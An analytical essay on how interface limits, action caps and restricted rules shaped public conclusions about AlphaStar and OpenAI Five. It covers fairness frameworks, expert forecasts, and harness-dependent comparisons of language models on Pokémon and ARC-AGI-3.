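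There appears to be no documented case of OpenAI Five or AlphaStar missing a strong play because of a mask. The closest example in a game comes from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A shogi bishop that reaches the far end of the board may promote, and players almost always promote it because it keeps its old moves and gains new ones. *ルール通りに動くゲームAIの作成* ("Making a game AI that moves according to the rules"), a set of lecture slides from 情報論理工学研究室 at Kindai University, describes a game on 21 March 2015 between the professional Takuya Nagase and the program Selene. Nagase captured a pawn with his bishop, gave check and chose not to promote. Selene did not recognise the move, left its king in check, which is illegal, and lost the game.

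The slides include two professional games in which not promoting was correct. Shogi forbids checkmating by dropping a captured pawn, and an unpromoted bishop, being weaker, can change whether a pawn drop is checkmate. An "always promote" rule would therefore fail in a few very important positions, though it would nearly always be right.

Selene is an imperfect parallel because it failed to recognise an opponent's move, and nothing indicates that it was a trained policy with a mask. The slides list the unpromoted bishop among the legal moves that programmers tend to forget, but don't explain why Selene lacked it. Still, the case shows that a program can lose a game because its list of possible moves omits a legal one.

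### Why an agent can work around a cap but not a mask

An agent with a capped action rate can learn to save its actions for a battle. Saving actions has no such benefit under a mask, because the mask depends only on the current situation. Even a very high score for a masked action has no effect, because the mask overwrites the score before the agent chooses.

An agent can sometimes make a masked action available by changing the situation. If a filter blocks a spell until a target is nearby, for example, the hero can walk towards an enemy until it can cast the spell. This helps only if the spell is still useful at that distance. If the filter hides an action in exactly the situations where it would be valuable, the agent cannot recover it by changing the situation.

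AlphaStar's first action cap discarded surplus orders after the agent had chosen them, so to the agent they resembled invalid actions without a mask. A designer could instead enforce a cap with a mask that hides every action except waiting once the allowance runs out. The agent would no longer waste choices on orders that would be discarded, but it could still save its allowance for a fight.

Viewers can catch an agent getting around a cap by counting its clicks in replays, as they did in January 2019. Replays can't show that a mask hid a good play, because the play never happens. To find out, designers would have to train a second agent without the disputed filter and compare the two, as Stappert and colleagues did with their stock-ordering agents.

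## How did the restrictions change what people concluded about these systems?

Hardly anyone outside the two research teams knew about details such as action masks. Most people judged AlphaStar and OpenAI Five by match scores and a few phrases in the developers' announcements, which only partly described the conditions of play.

### The claims as worded

When DeepMind announced AlphaStar's ten victories in January 2019, it wrote that the matches took place "without any game restrictions". The game itself was unrestricted, with no units removed or rules changed, but AlphaStar could play only as Protoss against Protoss on one map. DeepMind gave these conditions near the end of the announcement, long after criticising earlier StarCraft systems for relying on restricted rules, superhuman capabilities or simplified maps.

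In The Escapist's *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, the game developer Shamus Young listed the limits missing from claims that it had. Three races make six possible match-ups, and the ladder had seven maps in rotation, so AlphaStar had learned one combination out of 42. He compared beating TLO, a Zerg professional, at Protoss with beating Michael Jordan at hockey. He argued that the agent could rely on tactics suited to the single map it played on, and noted that the players met a new agent in every game. On his own site, Young (2019) added that he had no real problem with these conditions, but objected to claims that made AlphaStar sound as if it played under human-like limits.

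In October 2019 DeepMind used the phrase again, this time for an agent that played all three races on the public ladder. The same post lists the extra races and the ladder conditions among the differences from earlier work, which implies that the January matches had been restricted. The paper by Vinyals and colleagues similarly called AlphaStar the first agent to reach the highest league of a professional esport "without simplification of the game". This description is much more accurate than the January claim. The main exception is that AlphaStar played on only four of the seven maps.

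The October post also describes the camera and the tighter action cap, which are plainly restrictions. They don't contradict its claim about "game restrictions" if that phrase means limits on the game, as DeepMind evidently intended. Limiting the game would have weakened DeepMind's claim, but the limits on the agent strengthened it.

By contrast, OpenAI placed many limits on the game and few on the agent. Berner and colleagues write in their abstract that defeating OG shows that self-play "can achieve superhuman performance on a difficult task". Strictly, that task is the 17-hero version of Dota 2, and the paper describes the missing heroes and items early on, but most readers will take it to mean the full game.

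Two wins against one team are weak evidence that the agent is "superhuman", since an evenly matched team would win both games a quarter of the time. Berner and colleagues concede that one show match does not prove a broad understanding of the game, and give this as their reason for letting the public play the agent. Its record against professionals is better evidence: it won every game in its announced matches against four professional teams, including OG. An evenly matched team would do that less than once in 250 attempts. This supports the word "superhuman" for the restricted game, but is not evidence of how well the agent would play with the other 100 heroes.

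### DeepMind's case against OpenAI Five

In their review of related work, Vinyals and colleagues wrote that OpenAI Five, unlike AlphaStar, played under simplified rules with a subset of heroes, relied on hard-coded sub-systems and "did not limit their perception to a camera view". They also mentioned its handcrafted rewards.

All of these points are accurate, but the restricted hero pool is the most serious, because it means that OpenAI Five never played the full game against anyone. The hard-coded parts matter less than they appear to. They gave the agent human knowledge, but AlphaStar also got a great deal of it from recorded games. AlphaStar's method would, however, transfer more easily to another game with enough recorded matches.

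The camera is the weakest point of the comparison with OpenAI Five, since the AlphaStar agents that beat TLO and MaNa 5–0 had no camera either. The final AlphaStar had one, but it did not beat the best player in the world, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. DeepMind kept nearly all of the game and reached the top fraction of a per cent of players, while OpenAI cut the game down and beat the reigning champions. Neither result implies the other, and the paper does not show which was harder to achieve.

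OpenAI Five's best-known statistic also changed as people repeated it. The agent won 99.4 per cent of its public games. Berner and colleagues report this correctly in one place, but elsewhere write that it defeated 99.4 per cent of human players. Vinyals and colleagues turned this into 99.4 per cent of "online players", and DeepMind's David Choi, in his thesis, turned it into 99.4 per cent of professional players. Of the 3,193 teams that played the agent, 29 won at least one game, so 99.1 per cent never did, and most of the teams were made up of members of the public. AlphaStar's 99.8 per cent is the share of ranked players below its rating, so the two percentages cannot be compared.

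Later summaries have repeated the praise but misreported some of the history. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) calls OpenAI Five superhuman and places its victory over OG at The International 2018, where the agent lost both of its games. It also credits the system with effectively addressing "hero lineup diversity", although the agent's games against professional teams never used a pool of more than 18 heroes.

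### What the press and the players made of it

Journalists mostly repeated the developers' descriptions, sometimes dropping a qualifier. DeepMind wrote in October that AlphaStar had "the same kind of constraints" as people, while PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* said it had "the same constraints as human players". Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) presented the result as a milestone that could lead to software better able to handle the complexity of the real world.

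Scientific American, reprinting a report from *Nature*'s news pages, explained the limits as a way to make sure that AlphaStar was "truly out-thinking and not just out-clicking" its opponents. The limits could not ensure that, because the cap did not restrict precision. The same article contains evidence that AlphaStar's precision still showed. Players who had identified its accounts, partly because all three had played exactly the same number of games, saw actions in the replays that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person. TLO's statement that the agent did not feel superhuman was therefore not the only informed opinion, although the article does not describe the actions or name the players.

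The experts it quotes also disagreed. Jon Dodge of Oregon State University had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at StarCraft so soon, while Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland said that the game was "nowhere near being 'solved'". Both could be right, because Dodge's remark fits a program that beats nearly everyone, while Churchill was comparing AlphaStar with a world champion.

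After the January matches, some people expected training to make up for restrictions. An article in Game Developer anticipated that AlphaStar could get past the single map, the single match-up and the high action limits with more training. Irpan thought it more likely than not that AlphaStar would beat any professional within a year, even with limits on its speed. In July he went further and expected it to beat everyone in its anonymous ladder games, because he assumed that DeepMind would only announce a test it was sure to win. Irpan's *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (2019) calls the July prediction "decidedly wrong" and lowers his confidence in the earlier one from about 55 to 45 per cent.

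He also reported a rough consensus among observers that AlphaStar still had clear gaps in its game knowledge but won through very good mechanics. This is close to the complaint about the December agents, even though DeepMind had since cut the five-second cap by more than half. The cap seems to have changed people's view of how fair the matches were more than their view of why AlphaStar won.

Irpan was more favourable about OpenAI Five's speed in its win over OG. The agent's reactions looked to him like those of a person with excellent mechanics, whereas he had found the earlier version's less believable. The hero pool disappointed him, because strategies learned with 17 heroes might not work in the full game, so people could learn less from watching. He noted that OG, though champions, ranked 11th in one list of teams at the time, but he did not think this mattered, since an agent that reaches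 semi-professional level usually needs only more training to go further.

OG's captain, N0tail, said in an interview afterwards that his team would surely win at least one game out of five, and that over 50 games it would start to win very reliably. Nobody tested this, but the public games give it some support. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that one team won ten of them in a row. A team that finds a working strategy can apparently repeat it, because the agent does not learn between games.

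Canaan and colleagues also collected complaints about OpenAI Five's interface. A Motherboard article called its advantages "basically cheating", noting that tournaments had disqualified people for using mice programmed with sequences of actions. The AI researcher Mike Cook liked the project overall, but saw the agent interrupt spells and combine abilities in ways that looked impossible for people, despite its 200-millisecond delay. He warned that its skill in team fights could make it seem better at the whole game than it was. Players on game forums objected to the simplified rules, and Canaan and colleagues say this pressure led OpenAI to drop most of the restrictions.

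### A survey and an unsettled forecast

Korzekwa surveyed 20 people after the January broadcast, and they generally thought the matches unfairly favoured AlphaStar. Of 12 factors in the matches, they rated its peak speed and its freedom from having to move the camera as the most important. They rated the choice of map and of professional player as the least important, although Young had considered the single map one of the agent's main advantages. Some respondents would not rate AlphaStar level with the best humans even though it had beaten professionals ten times.

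The survey respondents were a small and unrepresentative group. Korzekwa recruited his Facebook friends, colleagues at AI Impacts and members of an effective altruism group, and five of the respondents had some connection with AI Impacts. On average they rated their knowledge of StarCraft at 4.6 out of 10 and their knowledge of AI at 4.9. They also answered before he had analysed the replays, so the survey cannot confirm his findings about speed. But it shows that interested people discounted the result because of the interface.

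*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that included an interface restriction in one of its questions. The survey asked machine-learning experts when AI would beat the best human StarCraft II players at least half of the time, "given a video of the screen". The median expert gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2021.

AlphaStar did not settle the 2016 expert survey's StarCraft forecast, because it received lists of units instead of video. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress* interprets the video condition as limiting only what the program receives while playing. On that reading, the raw interface would disqualify AlphaStar, but its use of recorded human games in training would not. In April 2020, AI Impacts' *Atari early* judged that AI was close to the StarCraft milestone but that nobody had met it exactly as stated.

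AlphaStar's record against the best players was also incomplete. MaNa was not the best player in the world, and the final agent won some games against professionals and lost others. A comment under *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress* reports that a newer version later won a series of show matches against Serral, the 2018 world champion. If those matches met the 50 per cent standard, only the video condition remained unmet.

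The wording affects how overoptimistic the experts appear. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) calculates that the 2016 respondents expected an average of 3.92 of their milestones to be met by January 2022, and finds that two were, in Atari games and poker. Adding StarCraft would make three. Both counts are within the range of one to seven that the forecasts allowed, but two is almost half below the expected number and three is about a quarter below it.

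*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept the milestone and its video condition. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa concluded that AI reached the top of the human range in 2018, but noted that the date depends on how narrowly the task is defined. The same wins can therefore meet one milestone but not another.

Video is probably not the right test. Korzekwa gathered from people who knew more about machine learning that an agent could probably learn to play from the screen. His median respondent expected an agent that did so at human-level speed to clearly beat the best humans within two years. This did not happen, and DeepMind announced that it considered its StarCraft challenge complete. An agent that played from video would have shown that it could both see and plan, but it could still have clicked with superhuman precision, which the 2016 wording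 did not limit.

### What would a fair match be?

Canaan and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of fairness. The table applies them to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. Its figures come from DeepMind and from Vinyals and colleagues, except for OpenAI Five's training time, which comes from the 2025 review.

| Kind of fairness | What it compares | AlphaStar and OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side perceives | Agents read exact values from lists, and people look at a screen |
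| Output | Possible actions, speed and precision | Neither agent used a mouse, and AlphaStar had an action cap |
| Experience | Time spent playing | Up to 200 years for each January AlphaStar agent, 45,000 years for OpenAI Five |
| Knowledge | Access to what others have worked out | AlphaStar learned from human games, and OpenAI Five bought items from its developers' lists |
| Compute | Computing power | AlphaStar played on one graphics processor, but each final agent trained on 32 specialised chips for 44 days |
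| Psychological | Fear, stress and tiredness | Only the people had any |
| Common sense | General knowledge of the world | An advantage for people |

Human competitions restrict only some kinds of advantage. Weight classes and drug bans in sports concern what Canaan and colleagues call input and output, but people praise a player who knows more or stays calmer. A machine with the same advantages may look unfair. Canaan and colleagues argue that parity on every count would require an artificial system "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human".

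It also argues that some popular demands are misguided. An agent that plays from the screen's pixels can still judge whether a target is in range far more accurately than a person. Taken to the extreme, requiring agents to play from pixels would delay research on game strategy until computer vision was solved, and requiring robot arms on a real keyboard would be a similar distraction.

The argument works well against its stated target, the idea that beating people at a game shows human-level intelligence. Most critics of AlphaStar were asking only whether it had won through faster and more precise clicking. An experimenter can test that by matching only the speed and precision of the two sides, without changing the agent's 200 years of practice. Canaan and colleagues themselves treat each kind of fairness as a matter of degree.

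They also expect later research to remove an AI's special advantages once it passes a benchmark. AlphaStar's move to a camera and a tighter cap on actions fits this, but several of its successors dropped the camera to save effort.

Many critics wanted limits that match human ability, and Choi gives a good reason for them. His thesis points out that chess without a clock becomes a search problem, while chess with a microsecond per move becomes a contest in writing fast programs. Changing how a player interacts with a game can therefore turn it into a different problem, which may not be the one that interested researchers. Korzekwa adds that we already know computers are fast, so we would learn more from a program that makes better decisions than people.

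It is hard to decide which human the limit should match. Young asked whether it should be the speed of the fastest player alive or of an average professional. He wrote that a limit that is too low cripples the program to make people feel better, and one that is too high lets it win with its reflexes. Readers of Korzekwa's article on LessWrong suggested deliberately setting the limit slightly below human ability, so that speed could not explain a win. DeepMind's experiment with different caps suggests that this is practical, since an agent with half the normal allowance was about as strong. If the agent lost, though, the handicap might be the reason, and a cap on actions does not limit precision.

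The former semi-professional who commented on the same article sees fast decision-making as the skill itself, and he rejected the whole debate. He predicted that critics who want the agent to use a mouse will next want it to have human eyes. His account fits how professionals play, but it undermines StarCraft as a test of the abilities that attracted researchers. DeepMind chose the game for its long-term planning and hidden information, and if quick execution can substitute for skill at these, a victory is poor evidence of that skill. He accepted this, and suggested that researchers interested in planning should pick a game such as Frozen Synapse, in which players plan their moves before seeing them carried out.

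Irpan reached a similar view in November 2019. Programs that became superhuman at chess and Go had to find better moves than people, but in StarCraft a program can win with "subhuman moves executed well". He blamed the game's design for this, not AlphaStar. Canaan and colleagues cite a different view from Haomiao Huang, who argued that DeepMind was developing techniques for real-world problems, so an agent should exploit its own strengths. That is a fair point about applications where speed is useful, such as controlling machinery, but it doesn't help determine whether the agent can plan.

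Another commenter on LessWrong proposed giving up on fairness and choosing limits that make the agent's play interesting to watch and analyse. He thought a delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds on every action might be enough on its own, because extreme speed and accuracy would then be worth little and the agent would have to think further ahead. Nobody would need to measure human ability first, and the idea has some support, since loosening AlphaStar's cap made the agent weaker.

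But no one has a measure of "interesting", so the designer would have to judge by taste when the limits were right. Delay also limits agents only partly. The Super Smash Bros. agents learned to predict what would happen during theirs, and the Blade & Soul agent beat professionals 11–1 with a human-sized delay by never letting them rest. A win under such rules might teach people new strategies, but it would be hard to tell from it how the agent's skill compared with theirs.

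These views conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. Limits just below human ability suit someone who wants to know why an agent won. A researcher looking for new strategies may prefer a harsher delay, and an engineer who wants the strongest possible controller needs no limits. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) seeks to address the complaint about unequal interfaces by changing how researchers report their results. That would help readers with any of these purposes, provided the report gives the conditions beside the score.

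Korzekwa concluded that, whether or not the matches were fair, AI can plan ahead, balance priorities and develop effective tactics, or else StarCraft can be played at a high level without doing those things well. Limits on speed and precision help to tell these possibilities apart.

### The same dispute over language models

The argument has returned in a different form with language models. AlphaStar's interface gave it abilities that no person has, while the software around a language model, which researchers call a harness, often makes up for things the model does badly, such as reading a screen or remembering what it did an hour ago.

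In April 2025, a widely shared post claimed that Google's Gemini had got further in the original Pokémon games than Anthropic's Claude. TechCrunch's *Debates over AI benchmarking have reached Pokémon* (2025) reported that the developer running the Gemini games had built it a custom minimap that identified features such as cuttable trees, so Gemini depended less on interpreting screenshots. When Gemini finished Pokémon Blue the following month, the developer warned against direct comparisons because the two models had different tools and received different information.

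In Canaan and colleagues' terms, this is a question of input, as it was with AlphaStar's unit lists, except that a person can see the trees without help. The minimap brought Gemini closer to an ordinary player, so it looks fairer than AlphaStar's view of the whole map. But the comparison was between two models, and only one of them had the minimap.

The best documented recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), when people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent. According to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), that run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and the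 same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up.

| Model | Set-up | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |

Claude's score comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Changing the set-up moved Astra's score by almost 30 points, more than three times the gap between the two models on the standard set-up. Astra leads when the comparison uses each company's best published figure, but Claude leads when both models use the same software.

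The argument for the standard set-up is that it keeps the comparison equal and stops a company from building its own knowledge of the games into the harness. OpenAI Five's purchase lists show how much human help a few scripts can provide. But a shared set-up may suit the way one model was trained to store notes or call tools, and penalise another for differences that have little to do with reasoning.

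Which figure to use again depends on the question. The adapted run shows what a company's complete product can do, as long as the adaptation contains no hints about the particular games. Comparing the models would be easier with Claude's score on a set-up adapted for Claude and both models' scores on new games that neither harness was built around. A harness that only helps a model remember and act should work about as well on the new games, while one that contains advice about the old games should lose most of its benefit.
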